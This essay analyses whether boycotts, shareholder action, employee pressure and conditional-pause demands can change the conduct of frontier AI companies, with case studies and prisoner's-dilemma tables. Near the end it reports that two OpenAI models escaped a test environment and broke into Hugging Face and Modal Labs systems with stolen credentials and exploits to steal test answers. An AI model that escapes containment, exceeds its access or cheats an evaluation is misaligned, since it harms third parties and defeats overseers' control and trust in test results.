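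ChatGPT was losing market share long before anyone organised against it. Alberto reports that its share of the US chatbot app market fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later. Over the same year, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent, and xAI's Grok from 1.6 to 15.2 per cent. QuitGPT regards xAI as worse than OpenAI, so Grok's growth suggests that many people were choosing chatbots for reasons unrelated to the campaign. Any estimate of how much QuitGPT contributed to ChatGPT's later losses would have to subtract this earlier trend.

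Alberto also estimates that 225 million people would have to leave to destroy ChatGPT. He bases this on a 25 per cent threshold from an experiment in which a committed minority of about that size could overturn a convention in groups of 20 people. He admits that the experiment was not about consumer products. QuitGPT can also succeed without destroying ChatGPT, as long as it makes OpenAI lose more by continuing its conduct than by changing it.

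### What OpenAI changed in the contract

Altman quickly announced plans to amend OpenAI's Pentagon contract, writing that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and adding that the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. By the end of that week, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for more safeguards because an earlier attempt had failed to reassure the public.

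This was a partial concession. QuitGPT had asked OpenAI to refuse both mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but Altman's announcement addressed only surveillance, and OpenAI kept the contract. QuitGPT had also demanded an end to the political donations, and in February it named this as its condition for ending the boycott. It was still campaigning in June.

OpenAI had less to lose by giving way on surveillance than by cancelling the contract, which helps explain why it made that concession. The surveillance clause ruled out something the company says it does not want to do. Cancelling would have meant losing the business and probably angering an administration that had just punished Anthropic. On 5 March, the Pentagon said it had formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

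It is much harder to say how far the boycott caused the amendment. OpenAI's staff were unhappy with the deal, and Amodei claimed in a leaked memo that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees". He was a rival in the middle of a dispute, and he later apologised for the memo's tone and called its assessment out of date. But Altman admitted his mistake at a staff meeting, according to QuitGPT itself. Anthropic's refusal also gave reporters an obvious standard for judging OpenAI's contract.

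The timing suggests that lost revenue was not the main reason OpenAI amended the contract. Altman announced the amendment within days, too soon for OpenAI to know much about how many subscribers would leave for good. The boycott had also been running for weeks without a public response. Then the news changed, and QuitGPT gave people who were angry about it something to do. The boycott probably added to the damage to OpenAI's reputation, but OpenAI might well have amended the contract without it.

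The record of other boycotts is more encouraging on donations. They have led American companies to make significantly smaller campaign contributions and politicians to refund a larger proportion of the money. But the Brockmans' $25 million was their own money, so OpenAI could cut its political spending without affecting theirs.

### Where the boycotters' money goes

QuitGPT has an advantage over most boycotts because ChatGPT is easy to replace. AIER, an American economic research institute, argues that a boycott's success depends mainly on how much time, money or quality people lose by switching to the nearest substitute. Rutger Bregman thinks ChatGPT users lose almost nothing. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that switching takes ten seconds and that the alternatives are just as good or better. In an extract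 from his column on the website Information for Practice, he compares switching to choosing a different coffee or beer.

Customers can return to a chatbot as easily as they leave it. Someone who deletes ChatGPT during a week of bad news can reinstall it the next month without telling anyone. According to Alberto, about 20 per cent of chatbot users now keep at least two of the apps, up from 5 per cent in late 2023.

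Many people who moved to Claude seem to have wanted to reward Anthropic as well as punish OpenAI. Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* calls buying to support a company a "buycott". Claude's US downloads rose by 37 per cent on 27 February and another 51 per cent the next day, and its in-app subscription revenue rose by 28 per cent and then 25 per cent on the same two days. Gemini's downloads rose by only 9 per cent. If people had only wanted to leave ChatGPT, Gemini should have gained more, since it was just as easy to download and better known.

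This is a good result for campaigners who want AI companies to refuse surveillance work. Anthropic risked a $200 million contract and lost its standing with the government, but its new customers made up for some of that. Other companies could see that refusing has benefits as well as drawbacks.

For campaigners who want to slow AI development, the result is much worse, because the money went to another frontier AI company, which can spend it on more powerful models. Alberto reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had more than doubled since late 2025, to $20 billion. People who object to all military AI also gained little. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in December to let the government use its systems for missile and cyber defence. Platformer adds that the company had recently taken part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms, and that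 Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them.

A boycott of the whole industry would keep customers from paying a rival instead. Marcus (2026) called for one in September in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. But supporters of that boycott have to give up the technology rather than switch products, which would be a lot to ask even of committed protesters. Most of the people Platformer's reporter spoke to at the QuitGPT rally in March used AI regularly, many of them every day, and several were loyal Claude users.

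### What investors want

An investor can press a company by selling its shares, voting against its managers or refusing to put in more money. Few will do so to support a campaign unless they expect the campaign to affect their returns. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, its investors reportedly told executives they supported the company, but their discussions centred on avoiding a ban that would stop military contractors from using its products. Some told Reuters they were frustrated with Amodei for antagonising officials. Whatever they thought of surveillance, they had a financial interest in settling the dispute.

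Investors can also help a campaign when they think public anger threatens the business. In 1991, the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dismissed its gay and lesbian employees, and activists responded with protests and a national boycott. The company's shares fell 26 per cent below their expected return in January, an unusually severe reaction, although there was no sign of lower sales. Shareholders eventually proposed a resolution to ban such discrimination. But activists and investors were still criticising the company's employment policies a decade later.

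The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island is a closer parallel to AI because the dispute was about safety. The public supported the plant at first. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, protesters persuaded many people that the plant was dangerous, investors lost confidence, and rising costs forced the Long Island Lighting Company to abandon it. The parallel is limited because the protesters could point to an actual accident and the plant needed a licence to operate. More generally, large campaigns against American companies in the 1990s and early 2000s tended to succeed against highly visible targets when the government also acted or the press paid close attention.

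### Shareholder resolutions at AI companies

Campaigners can put resolutions to a vote at Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, because all three are publicly traded. They could not do this at OpenAI when QuitGPT began, because the company had no public shareholders.

Shareholder votes have limited power. American shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. At Alphabet and Meta, shares with extra votes have long given Google's founders and Mark Zuckerberg control. Most outside shareholders can vote for a resolution at either company and it can still fail. Microsoft has no controlling founder, which makes it a better place to seek a majority.

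A shareholder resolution that loses can still bring publicity. The animal rights group PETA held stock in more than 80 companies in 2010, and Kellogg Insight reports that the group wrote its resolutions to get as much media coverage as possible. A large minority vote can also show executives that the complaint has spread beyond activists. Big funds are more likely to support a resolution asking an AI company for a safety report than one asking it to stop training new models, because a report costs shareholders very little.

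Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 will eventually allow campaigners to file shareholder proposals there too. Rules adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2020 require a shareholder to hold at least $25,000 of a company's stock for a year, or smaller amounts for longer, before filing a proposal. Someone who bought Anthropic shares on the first day therefore could not file one before November 2027.

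### Did the protests affect Anthropic's share price?

Protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters and at the Nasdaq building on the day the shares began trading, but there is little chance of finding an effect in the price. Anthropic had no earlier trading, and King and Soule's method needed 239 days of it to work out how a share's price normally moved.

A researcher could get around this by using the shares of other AI companies as a benchmark, but would still have to separate the effect of the protest from that of the listing on the same day. The price of a newly listed share depends heavily on how many shares are on sale, what the banks charged for them and how many buyers missed out. King and Soule dropped protests from their stricter test because of far less disruptive events, such as a dividend announcement.

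AI stocks also fell widely in the autumn of 2026. The method subtracts overall stock market movements, but if AI companies fall further than the market, the extra fall remains and can look like a reaction to a protest. Even a fall in Anthropic's shares after 19 November would therefore be weak evidence that the protesters had worried investors. A drop that Anthropic's competitors did not share would be better evidence, if it followed a well-publicised protest on a day with no other important news about the company.

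## Can protest work through a company's employees?

Employees are in some ways better placed than investors to change an AI company. Few people can build the most capable models, and rivals compete hard for them. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered a few researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. A researcher who objects to the company's conduct can leave, refuse certain work, or argue with managers who need to keep that researcher happy.

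OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023, after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within five days. No protest outside an AI company has had a comparable effect. But the staff used their power to reinstate Altman, so campaigners can't assume that employees with influence will use it to slow the company down.

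Researchers may also be losing some of this power as AI takes over their work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the models were doing more of the work every month. His comment appears in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a record of an open letter by AI company employees. If a company needs fewer people to build its next model, a walkout will do less damage.

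### How a protest could reach the staff

| Route | What campaigners hope for | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Staff decide that their work is dangerous | Employees who changed their minds and name the protest as a reason |
| Respectability | Staff become embarrassed about where they work | Resignations that cite the company's reputation, or higher pay to keep people |
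| Recruitment | Talented people refuse to join | More rejected job offers than at similar companies |
| Cover | Worried staff find it easier to speak up | More open dissent after a protest, with no other event to explain it |

Companies have most of this evidence and rarely publish it. One of the few public figures on recruitment concerns a scandal rather than a protest. In 2019, former Facebook recruiters told CNBC that the share of graduates from top universities who accepted the company's job offers had fallen from about 85 per cent to between 35 and 55 per cent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained millions of users' data. Facebook disputed the numbers. No comparable figure exists for a frontier AI company before and after a protest.

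The routes can also work against each other. Protesters who chant "Quit your job!" want staff to leave, while campaigners who want to give dissenters cover need them to stay. Before the July 2026 march, a campaigner's forum post, *You should come to the AI protest*, took the second approach. It invited the companies' employees and told them they would be marching for a goal their employers had already endorsed in principle.

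The post admitted that an employee might get in trouble with human resources, and that California's legal protections for workers' political activity might not cover everyone. It suggested bringing colleagues, because each person in a group of ten would attract less attention than one employee alone. It also argued that people who build the models have a credibility that other marchers lack. That is probably true, and it makes employees useful to the protest, but it doesn't show that protests influence employees.

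### Project Maven

The best-known success for employee pressure on military AI came at Google in 2018. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, which the Pentagon had set up in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage automatically. When employees learned about the contract, they wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 people, nearly 5 per cent of the workforce, signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

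On 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms.

The evidence that protest caused the outcome is unusually strong here. Greene reportedly told the same meeting that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was also small, at a reported $9 million, so Google could satisfy many employees without giving up an existing line of business, although leaked emails showed that managers had hoped to earn much more later.

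The victory did less to change military AI. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work, and Google continued to seek other defence contracts. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract.

In February 2025, Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which leaves room for military work. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google executive, justified the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead it. That July, the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

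Google's employees had probably lost some bargaining power by then. The company had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and engineers worried about layoffs are less likely to threaten to resign. Military customers had also become more valuable. Employees would have had to keep organising to protect what they won in 2018, and many of the campaign's leaders had left.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft employees had a harder fight. About 2,100 signed their petition, under 1 per cent of a workforce of about 228,000. Google's employees had signed theirs at about five times that rate. About 200 Microsoft employees, fewer than one in a thousand, pledged to refuse work for the military.

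The company also punished protesters from early on, usually saying that they had broken its rules on conduct or disrupted its business:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Microsoft fires two employees who organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza |
| April 2025 | Two engineers interrupt the company's 50th anniversary event; Microsoft fires one and ends the other's notice period early |
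| 15 May 2025 | Microsoft says its reviews have found no evidence that the military used its technology to harm people in Gaza |
| 19 May 2025 | An engineer interrupts a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and soon loses his job |
| 6 August 2025 | The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call report that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, stores vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Azure |
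| 15 August 2025 | Microsoft opens a new review |
| 20 August 2025 | Police arrest 18 people at a protest on Microsoft's campus |
| 26 August 2025 | Protesters occupy the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; the company fires four employees over that month's protests |
| 25 September 2025 | Microsoft cuts off some of the unit's cloud and AI services |

The Guardian's investigation was the immediate cause of the withdrawal. Employees had campaigned for more than a year without ending any service, and Microsoft's first review had cleared the company. Microsoft opened its second review nine days after the Guardian's new report, before the campus arrests and the office sit-in. Smith said the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, and thanked the newspaper for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its customers' privacy.

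The reporters had also identified a narrow problem that Microsoft could fix. The company's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it could withdraw services from one unit for violating them and keep its other Israeli contracts. Staff who objected to all military business had not offered it a compromise like this.

However, employees may have contributed to the press investigation itself, since the reporters used leaked Microsoft documents and interviewed people from inside the company. Protests also made it harder for executives to let the story fade during the review. The investigation was probably necessary for the September decision. Staff pressure may have made that decision more likely or faster, but this is much less certain. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, so the surveillance may have continued.

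Employees led the campaigns at both Google and Microsoft. The two cases show that employees can influence a company, especially over a single contract, but they provide little evidence that outside protesters can prompt employees to act.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several competing AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research deliberately, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

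The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day and soon passed 1,200. Andrew Trask, whose count appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared signatures that evening with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

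The Google figure is the least reliable. The employee total appears to cover only DeepMind, but people from other parts of Google also signed, including at least one from Google Cloud. The share of DeepMind employees who signed is therefore probably lower than this figure.

Anthropic's employees signed the letter at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. This fits Michaël Trazzi's argument that protesters outside Anthropic would find more sympathetic staff. But Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. Employees who signed were agreeing with management, which takes little courage and puts little pressure on the company.

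Signing also did not imply support for the protesters' demands. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports wide disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that the world might urgently want an indefinite ban.

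The 62 signatures from Meta may be stronger evidence of dissent than the 533 from Anthropic in the same count. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Meta employees who signed were publicly taking a different position from their chief executive. Campaigners who want to make it easier for employees to dissent might do more good at a company like Meta, where speaking up is harder, than at one whose leaders have already signed. But they would have fewer potential allies there, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent from the list.

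Some employees felt exposed even with their employers' approval. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 withheld their names.

### Did protesters bring about the letter?

There is little evidence that Stop the AI Race's July march led to the letter, although the letter appeared 17 days later and both the marchers and the signatories were worried about the race dynamic.

None of the 70 public comments in akrolsmir's copy mentions a march, a hunger strike or any other protest. Many signatories wrote about how quickly the models were improving. One, Walker Smith of Meta, cited a breach that OpenAI had disclosed days before the letter. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan also presents the breach as the background to the letter.

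Anthropic gave another reason for endorsing the letter, citing its own June research on AI systems that improve themselves. Sloan, who joined the march, quoted a post in which the company's research institute had already said that having the option of a pause would be good for the world. So the idea was circulating inside Anthropic before the July marchers arrived. The two nonprofits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, are not the groups that organised the march.

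Earlier protests might still have had some influence. Campaigners had been asking for a conditional pause since the hunger strikes of September 2025, and repeating a demand can make it seem less extreme. Signatories might also be reluctant to credit protesters, especially those who had chanted at them. Interviews with the people who drafted the letter would be better evidence than the dates.

A week after the letter was published, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, supported it in a press release, *STATEMENT*, and called for mandatory rules on AI. He emphasised that the warnings came from the people building the technology. Employees may therefore have more influence through government than through their own managers, who in this case did not have to change anything.

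### Public resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a post on X saying that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 115 million views within days. He had worked there for four months, and told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

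Coxon objected more to the race between AI companies than to Anthropic's conduct. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would eventually have to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger spoke out and kept his job, which is a good sign for anyone hoping that staff can argue from the inside, but so far neither man's statement has led to a known change in what Anthropic builds.

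Coxon did not attribute his decision to protesters. By the time he joined their November demonstration, he had already made up his mind.

Resignations can also remove a company's most determined critics. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave. Suppose 20 people in a department of 100 are seriously worried about safety. If ten of them quit and the company replaces them with people who are not worried, only ten worried people remain to resist the next dangerous decision.

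Employees who leave may also join another frontier company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 letter as an employee there. Such moves may help explain why Anthropic's share of signatures was so high. Making one AI company less respectable can also help a competitor recruit, much as the ChatGPT boycott helped bring customers to Claude.

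A resignation does the most good when the employee is hard to replace or reveals something outsiders did not know. Coxon's resignation did not clearly meet either condition, but it got far more attention than any march. Campaigners who chant "Quit your job!" at every passing employee are also addressing safety researchers, whose departure might make the company more dangerous.

### A conditional pledge by researchers

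Researchers who walk out alone risk their careers and probably won't slow anything down. To address this, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on an online forum, proposes that researchers promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company make the same promise.

The organisers would first survey researchers to find out what terms they might accept. If there was enough interest, they would collect pledges on a secure website, verify where each person worked, and keep the names secret until every company had reached N. Until then, the public would see only totals for unnamed companies. People who had pledged could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

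The post suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. N would then depend on the least willing company. If N had been 100 and signing the July letter had counted as a pledge, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have reached it on the first day, but Meta would have fallen short with 62 signatures. Far fewer people would promise to stop work than signed a letter their employers supported, and researchers in China could face consequences beyond losing their jobs.

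The organisers could leave out the reluctant companies, but then those companies would catch up. One commenter on the proposal estimated that the developers he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind, so a year-long pause would need people at xAI to take part. He also suggested that progress might depend more on computers and data than on researchers. The proposal's author replied that the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that the period in which a walkout could matter might be ending.

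The pledge also faces practical obstacles. A foreign researcher on an American H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. The author had found no risk-free way to check that someone works at a company without alerting the employer. The pledge remains a proposal and would need very careful organisation before anyone could sensibly sign it.

An unfinished pledge could still be informative. A public total of several hundred researchers willing to stop work would be stronger evidence of concern than a letter, because each would have accepted a real risk. A very low total would suggest that outsiders should not rely on employees to restrain the companies.

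### When pressure makes staff less willing to speak

A protest can also make employees side with their managers. An employee who has spent years trying to make a model safer may resent being called a murderer, and threats against staff would make sympathy for the protesters even less likely. Managers can then present the company as a group of decent people under attack. Coxon described something similar in Anthropic's attitude to outsiders, telling Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead.

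No one has measured whether protests have had this effect at an AI company. The people who appeared to be OpenAI employees and avoided eye contact with demonstrators in March may have felt shame or irritation, or just wanted to get to work. The effect probably depends on whom the protesters blame, because it is easier for employees to agree that the AI race is dangerous than that their coworkers are doing something evil.

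Employees who agree with the protesters may still fear for their jobs. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI replied the next day that they had committed a "significant breach of trust".

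OpenAI and the fired researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

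OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to decide who is right. Companies need to protect confidential information, and OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to dismiss the three critics. But colleagues who do not know exactly why it dismissed them cannot tell what is safe to do themselves. The researchers' letter says that former colleagues have become afraid to speak and work in ways that used to be normal at OpenAI.

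All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names, as had OpenAI's chief scientist. Hundreds of their colleagues also signed, so the letter is unlikely to be why they were dismissed. Protesters can help make such public statements feel normal, but they can do much less to protect an employee whose dispute with the company involves confidential information.

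## Can a company in a race agree to what protesters ask?

When Guido Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025, he wanted the company to stop its work on advanced AI immediately. Anthropic's executives could have agreed with him about the danger and still refused if they expected OpenAI and Google to keep going. Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, a game theory puzzle in which each side's result depends on what the other does.

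### Two companies and two choices

Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race. Each outcome has a score for each company, with company A's first. A company's score reflects everything it cares about, including profit, influence and its own safety.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather pause together than race together. But if B pauses, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and end up with 1 each. A protester who convinces A's executives that a shared pause would be best has not given them a reason to pause alone.

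Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races, so the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. If A thinks B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q to A on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. A should therefore pause if it thinks q is more than 1/2. In the first table, racing is worth 1 + 3q and pausing only 3q, so A does better by racing however likely B is to pause.

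Racing alone would be worth less to a company if regulators punished it or customers left. Campaigners can help bring about both, but the protests that King and Soule studied lowered share prices by an average of 1 per cent at most. The value of racing alone would probably fall much further for an executive who came to believe that the winner would lose control of its own AI.

### A demand built for the problem

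Under a conditional pause, company A has to stop only if company B does. If B refuses, A doesn't have to stop, so the promise never leaves A with a score of 0.

Suppose each company can sign a binding promise of this kind, and each can check whether the other has stopped. If both sign, both pause and get 3. If either refuses, both race and get 1. Signing therefore never leaves a company worse off than refusing, and it leaves the company better off if its rival signs too, even when racing alone is worth 4.

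A company that has signed might still be tempted to train a model in secret. If the two companies agree to pause for 12 months, and the scores in the first table are treated as monthly, a company that keeps its promise scores 36 over the year. One that cheats scores 4 a month until its rival notices and starts racing again, and 1 a month after that. If the rival notices after three months, the cheating company scores only 21. Cheating leads to a higher total than keeping the promise only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

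That calculation holds only if a few months' head start does not decide the race. If a model that improves itself could give the cheating company a permanent lead, its rival would have to notice much sooner. A penalty of more than one point a month would also deter cheating, because racing alone would then be worth less than pausing.

A loose statement of willingness doesn't change any of these numbers. In the first table, a chief executive can say the company would pause if others did, hear every rival say the same, and still gain a point by carrying on. The rivals know this, so they have no reason to stop either. In the second table, both companies want to match each other, so the same statement could help by raising q above one half. How useful a vague answer is therefore depends on which table is closer to the truth, and the executives may disagree about that.

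Adding companies makes agreement harder. The July 2026 marchers' condition covered every major lab in the world. If six developers each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all six would agree would be about 26 per cent. In practice, one company's agreement would make the others more likely to agree, but a single refusal would still release the rest from their commitments.

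### The hunger strikes and Davos

Reichstadter's demand had no such condition, but he offered the company an easier alternative. In Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*, he said that if Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wasn't willing to stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". A meeting would have done very little to set Anthropic back in any race. Anthropic did not respond, and Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days.

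Michaël Trazzi announced his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind on 5 September. Dazed reported that Denys Sheremet, who had travelled from Amsterdam, joined him on the third day. Trazzi fasted for about a week. Unlike Reichstadter, he asked only for a public statement from Demis Hassabis that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if all the other major companies agreed to do the same.

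Mikhail Samin, a critic of the hunger strikes, objected in an online discussion with Trazzi that the other companies would almost certainly never agree unless the US government made them. The statement would then tell people what DeepMind thought but would not stop anything. Samin thought Trazzi should ask companies to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps only if China did the same.

Another participant replied that this made the demand clever, because DeepMind could accept it while giving up almost nothing, since it would probably never have to keep the promise, and campaigners would get a lot of publicity. That is a fair defence of the demand as a campaign tactic. Once every chief executive has made the promise in public, none can easily use the others as an excuse. But if a company makes a promise because it never expects to have to keep it, the promise is poor evidence of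 what the company would do if the time came.

In January 2026, Hassabis came close to making the statement Trazzi wanted. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. He answered "I think so," as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

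Chang's question assumed that everyone else would agree, and getting that agreement is the hard part. Hassabis also said only that he would advocate for a pause, not that DeepMind would join one. He added that he was already on record about what he would like to see happen, and that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI came near. This suggests that he held the view before the hunger strike outside his office. Chang may still have taken the question from coverage of the strike. If so, the protesters helped to get an answer on the record without persuading Hassabis of anything.

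Amodei was asked for less and made a weaker promise. Stop The AI Race reports that he said at Davos he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. That fits the idea that agreement gets harder as more companies join. Because the race already had more than two companies, his statement did not commit him to act.

### The marches of March and July

On 21 March 2026, nearly 200 people marched to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, by Futurism's count. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

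Futurism left out the condition in the marchers' demand, reporting that they wanted Amodei to commit to pausing and called for "a complete stop to AI development". That condition is all that separates their demand, which a company could grant, from Reichstadter's. Campaigners who make conditional demands should expect others to drop the condition often, because "stop" fits on a placard more easily than "stop if everyone else does".

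The organisers also pointed out that OpenAI had already promised in its charter to stop competing if another lab was closer to AGI. But that promise applied only if OpenAI was behind, and the marchers wanted the leading companies to stop as well.

Anthropic moved closer to the demand on 4 June, when it published a blog post in favour of having the option to pause, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control, because several well-funded labs in several countries would have to agree.

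Sloan quotes the most important part of the post, where Anthropic wrote that if developers had systems to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is almost a commitment to a conditional pause, and it is more careful about verification than the marchers' wording.

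When he announced the July march, Trazzi objected to the word "expect", arguing that a chief executive who expects to do something has not committed to doing it. A company can abandon an expectation without breaking its word. Only four months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause and had faced complaints from people who believed it had made a commitment. It could drop an expectation with far less criticism.

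According to Hunter, hundreds of people made that argument at the companies' offices on 11 July. The organisers had expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Sloan said he would not have joined a general march against AI, but that this one had an objective a company "could conceivably" meet.

### The Hugging Face breach

Ten days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and the other was a research system that the company had not released. According to Nolan, the models found an unknown software flaw that got them onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Axios reports that the models broke into a second company,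 Modal Labs.

Altman said the security breach, an accident caused by OpenAI's own models, was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted the research system. So the company did stop some work, at least for a time, without waiting for its rivals.

The breach also tested a promise in OpenAI's safety policy to pause development at the level of risk it defines as "critical" until the company has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models might have reached that level. OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had when Nolan reported on the breach, and no outsider could force it to decide. Even a written promise is hard to enforce when it depends on a company's own judgement of its models.

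Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself. In July, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, Hassabis called for companies to share new models with an American standards body 30 days before launch. He said leading labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared the same month.

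### What the chief executives agreed to in September

The best-known statements came within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m., Musk wrote an hour later that "Dario is right", Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis said in the evening that the essay pointed towards the right path. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

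The four men had endorsed less than the marchers wanted. The central sentence of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," but he added that progress would still seem fast. Altman likewise said that pacing did not mean stopping.

Amodei's plan, as Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise it, ranks possible agreements between governments by difficulty:

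1. Ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons.
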